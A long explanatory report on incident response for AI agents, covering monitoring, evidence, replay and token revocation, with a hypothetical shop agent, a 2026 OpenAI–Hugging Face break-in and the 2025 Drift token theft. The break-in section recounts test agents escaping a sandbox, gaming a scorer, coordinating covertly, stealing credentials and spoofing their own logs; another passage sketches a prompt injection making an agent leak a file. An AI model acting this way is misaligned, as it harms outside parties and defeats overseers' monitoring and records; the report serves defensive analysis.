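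The share of incidents classified as intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, according to MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to classify the same database. The share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for around half of all reported incidents.

MIT's rising trend doesn't mean that attacks on AI are becoming more common. A fraudster who clones a voice to steal money acts intentionally but uses the AI system rather than attacking it, which NIST would call misuse. In-Q-Tel's 2021 examples of intentional incidents were all attacks on AI systems, so it is unclear how it would have classified this kind of fraud. The 95% figure and MIT's trend therefore measure different things, and both could be right.

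MIT has also tested how consistently people classify these reports. For its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified reports of the same ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm scored only 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Language models matched the reviewers' final joint answers most easily on questions of cause, such as whether the harm was intentional. The tracker's trends in cause may therefore be more reliable than its trends in severity, though ten incidents is a very small sample.

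Reported incidents are rising quickly. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, wrote that reports to the database grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 passed the 2024 total. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, recorded 148 additions between May and July 2026. Part of the growth may come from journalists' interest. Hoffmann warns that the press favours striking stories and current controversies, so the database probably contains too many cases of deliberate misuse and too few of integration harm.

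*From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of 962 incidents in the database, accepts that press reports have not taught engineers much about why systems fail, though the database was originally meant to do so. It argues that the reports are more useful for studying what happens afterwards between developers, deployers, victims and lawmakers. Press coverage of the shop's leak would probably be useful in the same way. A journalist could interview the victim and print the shop's apology, but would usually have to rely on the shop to say whether the cause was an attacker, a mistake or a shortcut the agent took.

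## Monitoring: the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Someone has to notice that the shop's agent sent a stranger the file before the shop can ask why. The first gap ExecutiveGov lists is that conventional monitoring, which covers networks, endpoints (single devices, such as laptops and servers) and identities, may miss what goes wrong inside an AI system.

### What each layer records

Network monitoring records which machines connect to each other, when, and how much data they exchange. Endpoint monitoring runs on one device and records which programs start there and which files they open. Identity monitoring records which account signed in, from where, and what it did with its permissions. All three look for known signs of attack or unusual activity. Signing in at 03:00 would be unusual for a clerk but may be routine for an agent that works every night.

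Suppose the shop's agent reads a complaint with a hidden instruction and emails a confidential file to the sender, using its own valid credentials.

| Layer | What it shows | Why it may raise no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Network | The agent's server connects to the mail provider | It does so hundreds of times a day |
| Endpoint | The agent's usual program runs and opens a file | The server has no malicious software |
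| Identity | A valid token opens the file store and the mailbox | The agent has permission to use both |
| Mail server's log | A message with an attachment goes to a new address | New customers write in every day |
| Reasoning layer | The complaint, what the model wrote about it, and its decision to call the email tool | Someone, or some software, has to read the record |

Software that scans outgoing mail might stop the file if the shop had labelled it confidential. Otherwise, the only clear sign of trouble is in the reasoning layer, which would also help the shop tell a planted instruction from a misread request or a shortcut. All three look the same in the mail log. A change in the model's behaviour is harder to see in any single record. If an agent slowly starts approving refunds it used to refuse, each approval may look reasonable, and the shop would have to compare this month's decisions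 with last month's to notice the change.

A separate NIST report, AI 800-4 of March 2026, examines barriers to monitoring deployed AI systems. The developer of the agents that broke into Hugging Face was still testing them, and companies may switch off some of the usual safeguards during testing.

### How the agents got out

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was measuring how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that it had turned off the filters that normally block hacking so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct access to the internet. The agents could install software through a shared internal server, and they used that server to get out of the sandbox.

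Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some were probably impossible. Agents stuck on those 198 looked for other ways to get a passing score. They had learned during training that they could leave notes for each other on the shared server. One of the first notes, on 12 May, two days before NIST's workshop, asked other agents to upload a missing file. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, and on 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the server.

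OpenAI rebuilt the server on 5 and 6 July and resumed testing on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, and on 10 July one of them found 14 users' login credentials that were already exposed on the internet. Early on Saturday 11 July, an agent tricked Hugging Face's systems into disclosing passwords and keys. That afternoon, agents began running their own commands there. Within 13 hours, they went from controlling a single process to having administrator powers over several groups of Hugging Face's computers. They also copied four private collections of source code. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

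The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and roughly 1,200 of them found the main message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

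METR found that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. They had worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not set up such a check. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they expected the results to help the other agents.

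### Who noticed, and when

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent use the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports none |
| 27 June | A security tool at OpenAI detects a machine probing others on the internal network | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | The shared server has failed under the agents' traffic | OpenAI revokes the agents' credentials, rebuilds the server and resumes testing two days later |
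| By 13 July | Hugging Face's AI system connects several security alerts | Hugging Face cuts off the attackers, and announces the break-in on 16 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detects unusual use of accounts linked to OpenAI's shared server | OpenAI stops the test that day and finds the link with Hugging Face the next |

Hugging Face was the first to recognise the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a language model that sorts real threats from the daily noise in the company's security records. According to the security firm Anzenna, the system put the signals together correctly but did not raise the alert's priority or call the on-call staff. The agents did much of their damage over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

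OpenAI took about a week longer, and it discovered its part in the break-in through an alert about something else. On 17 July, it had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, agents attacking OpenAI's own systems in separate test runs triggered the alert. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because an intruder had taken them. OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the incident the following day. The alert at OpenAI came more than eight days after an agent first obtained secrets from Hugging Face.

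Even then, responders were slow compared with the agents. The alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In between, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets and took full control of one of the machines underneath the shared server. Participants in NIST's workshop had warned about this difference in speed.

Most of what is known about OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. However, the report openly describes the missed alerts, and a company has little reason to invent such failures.

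### Alerts without action

The break-in is a weaker example of the gap in IR 8621 than the emailed file. Conventional monitoring worked at OpenAI at least twice before the agents reached Hugging Face, with the network alert two weeks before and the server failure six days before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) makes the same judgement in its title. That judgement seems right for the period before 11 July.

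By 27 June, the responders had traced the probing to a hacking test and found that the agents were using the shared server both as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. Knowing about the test probably made the alert seem less serious, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers. But these agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, so the message board should have alarmed the responders regardless of the test.

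On 5 July, staff treated the problem as a break-in to one server. They closed the hole, revoked credentials and told the server software's developer about the flaw the next day. These steps roughly match NIST's guidance for dealing with a human intruder, but the intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing. When the test restarted, a new batch of agents faced the same impossible tasks and found another hole within a day. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance, although on-call staff had found it eight days earlier.

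Reasoning-layer monitoring would probably have helped, because the agents wrote openly about their plans. One wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it found the board. OpenAI says the system it now uses, which reads models' written reasoning along with their actions, would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company expanded the system after the incident, when it knew what to look for. A day's warning would also have helped little if the person on call had again decided that the test could continue.

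OpenAI also had the records, and later gave METR some 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw reasoning. But nothing was reading them at the time, because OpenAI had aimed its monitoring of reasoning mainly at coding agents that its staff used, not at research runs. The workshop's recommendation to introduce reasoning-layer telemetry should therefore also cover reading the records, since a company that only collects them is in much the same position as OpenAI was in July.

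Some of OpenAI's changes since then concern how staff respond to alerts. Its monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity. This reverses the decision of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. Fortune (2026) reports that the company is also watching its agents' tools and actions more closely.

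OpenAI is also writing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. It found that such behaviour did not always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents. The on-call engineer in June faced a version of the classification problem described earlier. No outside attacker was behind the agents, and they had not yet harmed anyone outside the company, so it was easy to conclude there was no incident.

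### The limits of reading a model's reasoning

OpenAI's transcripts show how quickly these records grow. Many ran to millions of tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged two million tokens each, they would contain about two billion words, and someone reading full time would need more than 60 years to finish them.

METR had to give most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data, and METR did not notice for some time. Another summarised an agent's attempt to insert malicious code at Hugging Face without making clear that the agent had disguised it with a harmless description. METR found that its AI readers often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. The readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, so METR could not rule out that they had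 lied. A company takes the same risk when it uses a model to monitor copies of that model.

The analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing, roughly $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided free. Routine monitoring would probably cost less per transcript, because METR ran many experiments on the same material. A live monitor could read each transcript once, perhaps with a cheaper model. But it would have to read the transcripts of every agent, including the great majority that do nothing wrong.

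When Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the work was blocked by safety filters that could not tell a defender studying malicious commands from an attacker writing them. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that it could run on its own computers. It now advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need one.

Running the model in-house also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Ordinary reasoning-layer records can be sensitive too, because they can contain everything an agent reads. The shop's records could include names, addresses, complaints and perhaps medical details that a customer mentioned when asking for a refund. The shop would create a second copy of its most sensitive data, and would have to decide who may read it and how long to keep it in case of an investigation.

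If the shop rents its model from a vendor, it may not be able to get the full record. Hugging Face had its own logs of the attack, but on 16 July it still didn't know which model had carried it out or what that model had written. METR had far better access, but OpenAI allowed it to publish only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, to protect intellectual property. METR paraphrased others. Since both the victim and an invited investigator faced limits, an ordinary customer should not assume that the vendor will hand over a model's reasoning after an incident.

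A model's written reasoning also may not reflect what drives its actions. According to cyberwarrior76's blog post *The OpenAI-Hugging Face ExploitGym Incident*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested leading models for cheating and found that they often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. A monitor that read only the reasoning could miss those cases.

OpenAI's agents were much more open, even about deceiving the scorer. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their written reasoning, so training has put little pressure on them to hide anything there. If so, a developer that punished a model for what its monitor found in the reasoning might teach it to write less, which would make the monitor less useful.

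Agents may also tamper with the record of what they did. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which an agent had made the record show one command while a different one ran. All of these were small and fairly obvious tests. In one, the transcript shows a command to print "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately see. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless the monitors read a different log from the transcripts METR received. METR adds that the transcripts showed the agents preparing to do this, but that it might have missed subtler cases.

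### Checking an agent's account

Investigators can address many of these doubts by comparing the agent's account of what it did with the separate logs kept by the systems it used. If the mail server logged an email that doesn't appear in the transcript of the shop's agent, the shop should trust the server's log.

This kind of comparison solved the Hugging Face case. Besides the two matching credentials, Hugging Face had found in its own investigation the name of OpenAI's shared server and the outside account where the agents had stored files. None of this required trusting what an agent had written about itself. METR made a similar check by taking 100 random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

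Outsiders can sometimes help too. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article by a threat intelligence team, says the team found two public pages on Hugging Face where agents had left files during the attack. The team retrieved 510 of the 544 files, including the agents' tools and stolen data, and could follow parts of the operation command by command. The files covered less than nine hours of an attack that lasted about 108 hours.

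Investigators can infer something about motive from logs of actions. Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions from its own logs and from others that the agents had left on an outside machine. Adrien Carreira, who helped write its technical account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was exploring what it could do, Fortune (2026) reported in July. But only OpenAI's records showed that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, and that impossible tasks had led them to look for a way to cheat. Hugging Face could close its security holes without knowing this, but OpenAI needed to know it to stop the next group of agents from trying again.

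The comparison works only if the agent can't alter both records. By 19 July, agents had administrator control of the machines that held the message board, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until the next day. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed or deleted messages, but can't rule it out. The secrets they read that afternoon included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An organisation that wants independent logs therefore has to keep them, and the passwords that protect them, somewhere its agents don't have permission to access.

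## Evidence: the court order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

Independent logs can establish what an agent did, but investigators also have to explain why it did it. Microsoft's security blog explains that with ordinary software, responders can run the same input again to find the fault and to prove that the patch works. An AI system may respond differently to the same input, which is the evidence gap described in IR 8621. Investigators then depend on records from the time, and Saul told the workshop that a record nobody collected before the incident "does not exist".

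### What a replay needs

Suppose the online shop learns on Friday that its agent emailed a customer's file to a stranger on Tuesday. To replay Tuesday's request, the shop needs everything the model received and everything else that shaped its answer. A single missing item can make the replay fail.

| Record | How its absence could defeat the replay |
|---|---|
| Model version | The vendor replaced the model on Wednesday, and the new one ignores the trick |
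| Settings | The shop tests with a setting that makes unusual answers rarer |
| System instructions (the shop's standing orders to the model) | Someone has since added a rule against sending files to new addresses |
| Retrieved documents | The agent looked up a privacy policy that staff have since rewritten |
| Memory | A note the agent saved last month described the stranger as a trusted customer |
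| Tool calls and their results | The customer database returned two people with the same name on Tuesday, and returns one today |

Several of these can change within a week. The tianpan.co blog post *Agent Incident Forensics* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a customer complains about a refund that an agent issued six days earlier. Since then, staff have edited the prompt four times, the company has switched to a cheaper model provider and rebuilt the index the agent searches, and the software has cut the conversation history to save space. None of these changes is unusual. The audit log still shows which agent issued the refund, but the company can no longer explain why.

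The customer's message is often a small part of what the model reads. Before each call, the agent's software assembles a longer text from the instructions, the conversation so far, retrieved documents and earlier tool results. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary, recommend logging this text and the model's output. They also recommend recording the action the software extracted from that output, the tool's response, any checks and retries, and the change to the agent's stored state. The final answer alone often doesn't show where two runs diverged.

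Lambros uses the term "reproducibility envelope" for what an organisation must capture in advance, but the abstract NIST published doesn't list what the envelope contains. RockCyber warns that if an attacker has planted a false note in an agent's memory, responders who fix the problem by deleting the note before copying it also destroy the evidence.

According to Saul, customers often have no logs of prompts and answers, no history of model versions and no trace of an agent's decisions. They may also lack records of who used the training data, what the system searched for in its document store, and how its behaviour drifted over time. Saul suggests a reference card that starts with a business function, such as refunds, and lists the questions an investigator would ask, the log that might hold each answer and the query to run. Analysts should then practise retrieving the evidence. The practice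 seems the most useful step, since a company that has never tried it may not know that its software cuts off long prompts or records a tool call without the result.

According to ExecutiveGov, IR 8621 also stresses detailed records of models, data sources, agents, infrastructure, identities and outside dependencies. From these records, the shop could learn which model was running on Tuesday, but not what the model read. The October practices for AI training go further. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, organisations should preserve the model's weights, the numbers that define a trained model, and the environments it ran in, as far as an investigation needs them. A developer can do this with its own models, but the shop rents its model and has no weights to preserve.

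### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Even a complete envelope may not reproduce Tuesday's email. A language model generates an answer one token at a time. It scores every possible next token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. In ordinary use, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text before the model scores the next one.

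A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of each token. In a simplified example with four possible tokens, Hydari and Iqbal calculate that the most likely token has an 87% chance of selection at a temperature of 0.5, 64% at 1 and 45% at 2. A different token may change only an adjective in a chatbot's reply, but a few different tokens can make a support agent pass a case to a human instead of looking up an order. Two runs that differ in this way then receive different information and may have little in common.

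The randomness here comes from an algorithm that produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same "seed". If the shop had recorded the seed and could recreate everything else exactly, it would get the same tokens again. Another option is to set the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token. This should make every run identical, but in practice it often doesn't.

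Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent a large open model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, according to *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring the values of language models. The answers differed because of rounding combined with the way providers share their machines among customers.

Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a common 16-bit format. The next number above 1 that BF16 can hold is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back down to 1, and the same happens when it adds 0.0027.

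Rounding by itself isn't random. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a graphics processor repeats one large multiplication 1,000 times and gets exactly the same result each time. But Hydari and Iqbal explain that providers process many customers' prompts together in batches. The size of a batch can change the order of the sums, so Tuesday's answer may have depended partly on how many other people were using the service at that moment. No customer could record how busy the service was, and the provider would have trouble recreating those conditions.

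These differences are tiny, and they matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model on one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another set-up, "have" was slightly ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that point on.

To measure the effect, they ran four small open models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. For one model that reasons at length before it answers, accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and answer length varied by about 9,000 tokens. The accuracy of two models that don't reason at length varied by less than 2 points on the same test. Long reasoning gives a small difference more chances to grow, which is a problem for anyone investigating agents, since agents tend to work through many steps.

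The 9-point figure shouldn't be read as an estimate for the shop's agent. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models, and the experiment changed the hardware on purpose. It also measured correct answers in mathematics, not harmful actions. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) is more useful for predicting when a replay might differ. It measured token probabilities across several processors, batch sizes and models, and found that they varied negligibly near 0 or 1 but significantly between 0.2 and 0.8. An agent that was almost certain to send the file will probably send it again in a replay. If the decision was close, rounding could change the result even at temperature zero.

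Engineers can remove much of this variation, but doing so slows the machines. Yuan and colleagues found that calculating with 32-bit numbers reduced the 9-point variation to zero, although answer lengths on other tests still differed a little. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 answers were identical. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the resulting loss of throughput, the amount of work a machine completes in a given time, at about 61.5%, while *GYROval* gives roughly 33% for deterministic settings in serving software. Either slowdown would be expensive for a provider to accept on every request. A provider might be able to afford it on a few machines reserved for investigations, but those machines would reliably reproduce only their own answers, not necessarily the one an ordinary machine originally gave.

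The shop can't make these changes to a rented model anyway. *GYROval* quotes Anthropic's documentation, which warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero.

The traces an agent leaves can also vary. *Foundations for Agentic AI Investigations from the Forensic Analysis of OpenClaw* examined what an investigator could recover afterwards from a widely used AI assistant, and found substantial variation in the traces it produced. An agent given the same job twice may use different tools and create different files, so a missing file is weak evidence that the agent didn't do something.

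### How many replays are enough

If a failure occurs only sometimes, investigators have to repeat the request. Suppose the agent sends the file with probability p each time it reads the stranger's complaint. The chance that it never sends the file in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing the failure at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the shop needs about 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

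| Chance of failure per run | Chance of seeing it in 50 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | 29 |
| 1% | 39.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 29,956 |

Fifty replays would, more often than not, miss a failure that occurs once in 100 runs. Even much rarer failures matter to a busy company. If an agent handles 10,000 complaints a day and leaks a file in one of every 10,000, it will leak about one file a day, but an investigator would need about 30,000 replays to be reasonably sure of seeing a leak.

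The formula also assumes that each run is independent and happens under the same conditions as the original. If the shop uses the same seed on a fully controlled machine, it will get the same answer 299 times, which is equivalent to a single run. If the agent acted on a note that has since disappeared from its memory, the failure may be impossible to reproduce, however many times the shop tries.

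A failed replay therefore can't show that the incident didn't happen, since investigators already know from the mail server's log that it did. After 299 clean runs, the failure rate under the replayed conditions is probably below 1%, because a higher rate would produce such a streak less than 5% of the time. Either the failure is rare, or the replay lacks something that was there on Tuesday. Investigators can't tell which from the replays alone, and a record of the assembled text would help most at this point.

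A successful replay shows that these conditions can produce the failure, but other conditions might produce it as well. The shop can learn more by changing one thing at a time. Suppose it runs the complaint 1,000 times with the hidden line and 1,000 times without it, and the agent sends the file 300 times in the first set and once in the second. If the shop's records confirm that the line was in Tuesday's email, the planted instruction is by far the more likely cause. For a fair comparison, the shop must have kept the email and enough of the surrounding conditions, but it doesn't need to reproduce Tuesday's exact answer.

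The same arithmetic applies to repairs. If the agent used to fail once in 100 runs, a single clean run after the fix is very weak evidence that the fix worked, because the unrepaired agent would have passed 99% of the time. Microsoft therefore recommends sustained testing under varied conditions and a period of monitoring after each repair.

### Records that contain other people's lives

MeriTalk reports that workshop participants identified a tension between preserving prompts, outputs and tool records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. Microsoft also says that AI systems often log little, delete records early and anonymise what users type to protect such information, which leaves investigators with less evidence. It advises organisations to settle the conflict before an incident, because deciding during one is no easier.

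A lawsuit can take part of that decision away from a company. In 2025, during litigation between The New York Times and OpenAI, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI objected.

The order was part of civil discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains evidence from the other. It was meant to keep evidence available for the case, whereas incident responders want to stop a harmful event and find its cause, often within hours. A judge can hear arguments about how much a party should keep and for how long, but when a company preserves its own records after an incident, usually nobody involved in the decision represents the customers whose messages it is keeping.

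Still, some of the problems are the same. An order to preserve records can't bring back those already deleted, and an incident team that suspends deletion on Friday will have lost Tuesday's prompts if they were kept for only two days. In both cases, the company may also hold private messages from people who have nothing to do with the dispute or incident. The shop should therefore be careful about promising customers that it will delete their chats after 30 days. It can say that it normally does so, but that a court order or an investigation may require it to keep some for longer.

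Conversations alone are also limited evidence. A saved chat contains what the user typed and what the system answered, which may be all a court needs if the dispute is about the words. But an engineer who wants to know why the system gave an answer might not be able to replay the conversation if the transcript omits the system instructions, retrieved documents and settings.

### Keeping less, or showing it to fewer people

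The simplest protection is to delete records after a fixed time. Deleted records can't be stolen, but investigators can't read them either, so the right period depends on how long incidents take to come to light. Saul advises customers to check that their logs last at least as long as their average time to detect an incident, starting with the most important systems. Relying on the average is risky. If four incidents took 5, 10, 15 and 90 days to discover, the average is 30 days, and a company that kept its logs for 30 days would have lost those from the start of the 90-day incident.

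The break-in at Hugging Face shows how far back the evidence of an incident can go. OpenAI's agents were leaving notes for one another on 12 May, and OpenAI stopped the test on 19 July, 68 days later. If OpenAI had kept its records for only a month, investigators would have seen the attack but not how the agents learned to work together.

A company can shorten its normal retention period if it can suspend deletion quickly. Suppose the shop's agent has 2,000 conversations a day and the shop keeps them for 90 days, a total of 180,000. When a customer reports a leak, the shop could set aside one week's conversations, or 14,000, and let the rest expire on schedule. Somebody needs the authority to do this at a weekend, and somebody has to end the hold afterwards, or the shop will gradually build up conversations that it never deletes.

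Restricting access protects privacy without removing anything an investigator might need. The shop could encrypt the full records, require two people to approve each search and log who looked at what. This works better against curious employees than against an attacker who steals the keys. It offers no protection from a court, which can order the company to hand over the records. Of the methods here, only deletion and redaction reduce what a court could obtain.

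Redaction, or removing personal details before storage, can also remove evidence of what caused an incident. In the misread request, the agent confused two customers who shared a name. If the shop's software replaced every name with "[customer]", an investigator would see an ordinary request and an answer they couldn't explain. Replacing each name with a consistent stand-in would work better, because both customers would appear under the same false name and the investigator could still see the confusion. Stand-ins based on account numbers would hide it again, because the two customers have different accounts. In the planted-instruction case, software that removes email addresses might delete the address the thief wanted the file sent to.

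Redaction also changes the input, so replaying a redacted record might not reproduce the original result. If the decision was close, a different name might be enough to change it. Redaction is safer for records kept to study trends than for those needed to explain a single event.

A company like the shop would probably do best to keep the complete record for a few months under tight access, with a way to suspend deletion, and then reduce it to the parts that contain little personal information. These could include the model version, the settings, the names of the tools the agent called, and a hash of each document it read. A hash is a short code calculated from a document's contents, which lets an investigator check whether a surviving copy is the one the agent used. A year later, the shop could still establish that the agent was running an old model with a since-corrected policy, but it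 could no longer replay the conversation.

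## Access and containment: the 2025 theft of Drift tokens

While investigators work out why the shop's agent emailed a file to a stranger, someone has to stop it from sending another. Unplugging its server may not be enough, because an agent acts through accounts, keys and tokens at many other services. Saul told the workshop that responders' inventories omit these non-human identities, and listed six kinds: service accounts, API keys (fixed codes that one program presents to another), OAuth tokens, trust arrangements between agents, credentials for automated pipelines, and the secrets of the software that coordinates agents. If someone steals one, the team can't tell what it gives access to, what its normal use looks like, how to cancel it, or which part of the business will stop working once it is cancelled.

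### How an access token works

Websites that needed a user's data from another site used to ask for the user's password to that site, sign in as the user and take whatever they considered necessary, according to IDPro, an association of digital identity professionals. OAuth, a widely used standard, replaces the shared password with a token.

Suppose the shop wants its agent to read and send email. An administrator signs in to the mail provider with a password and a second check, and approves those two permissions. The provider's login service then issues an access token, a string of characters that the agent presents with every request. The mail server checks the token and does not receive the password. Microsoft's access tokens last an hour by default. The login service also issues a refresh token, which the agent exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. At each exchange,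 the login service checks whether the agent is still authorised.

Unlike a password, which proves who someone is, a token sets out what its holder may do and for how long. The shop's token opens the mailbox but not the payroll. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, so a thief who copies one needs neither the password nor the second check. In *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post on agents' identities, Fisher and Galluzzo warn that people often leave tokens and API keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. They recommend DPoP, a technique that makes a token useless without a secret that only its rightful holder has. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens.

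The mail server can contact the login service to check the token on every request, or it can check only the token's expiry date and the login service's digital signature. The second method is faster, but it cannot detect that the login service has revoked a token. For this reason, according to AARC's *Recommendations for token lifetimes*, a guide for research networks, OAuth's procedure for revoking tokens does not necessarily work on signed ones.

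Disabling the agent's account stops it from getting new tokens, but a token it already has may work until it expires. According to Microsoft, Microsoft 365 users used to keep their access for up to an hour after an administrator revoked it. Microsoft's login service now notifies email and some other services almost immediately when access is revoked.

The delay can also depend on what the administrator does. According to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), the researcher Fabian Bader tested 15 scenarios and found that some tokens outside the new system also stopped working early, for example when an administrator disabled or deleted the account. Bader ran only one series of measurements, so a company should test its own services.

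Suppose an administrator disables an agent's account, but its access token still works for another 60 minutes. An agent making 30 calls a minute could make up to 1,800 more calls in that time, while a clerk opening one record a minute could open only 60. A five-minute token would limit the agent to 150 calls. But if the administrator revokes the access token and forgets the refresh token, the agent can use the refresh token to get a new access token.

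The time people take to decide adds to this. At the same rate, an agent could have made about 10,000 calls in the five and a half hours between OpenAI's alert on 19 July and its first steps to stop the test. Shortening the token's life from an hour to five minutes would have prevented 1,650 calls, far fewer than a quick decision would have prevented.

### What the attackers took

Drift is an AI chat product that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, sells software for sales teams. Many of these companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records, so Salesloft held tokens that gave access to the data of hundreds of companies.

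The attackers first got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which summarises an investigation by Google's security firm Mandiant, the attackers downloaded code and added a guest user between March and June 2025. They then entered Drift's systems in Amazon's cloud and took the tokens.

In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's threat intelligence team (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the theft of Salesforce data from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers copied records of accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases. One of the sample queries Salesloft published fetched up to 2,000 support cases at a time. At that rate, the 1,800 calls in the example above could return 3.6 million records.

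The attackers mainly wanted more credentials. They searched the stolen records for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases can contain these because people sometimes paste in a password or key when asking for technical help.

Google estimated that the theft potentially exposed more than 700 organisations, including the security companies Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks and Proofpoint, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Maps Three Salesforce Attack Paths* (2026). The number that lost data may be lower. Sign-in monitoring gave little warning because the requests came through a connection that each customer had approved.

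### Who cut off what

Five separate steps over 16 days closed the attackers' routes.

| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they cut off | What could still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft with Salesforce | Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce | Drift's tokens for other services |
| 27 August | Salesforce | Drift's connection to Salesforce, including any that customers had restored | Drift's tokens for email |
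| 28 August | Google | Drift's email tokens and its connection to Google Workspace | Drift's connections to other companies' services |
| 28 August | Salesforce | All other Salesloft connections to Salesforce | The same connections |
| By 5 September | Salesloft | The central keys behind Drift's OAuth tokens, and then Drift itself | API keys that customers managed themselves |

The first step ended the attackers' access, but it came two days after the last theft that Google dated, too late to save the Salesforce data. In an alert that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out that the alert did not mention that the tokens had been stolen.

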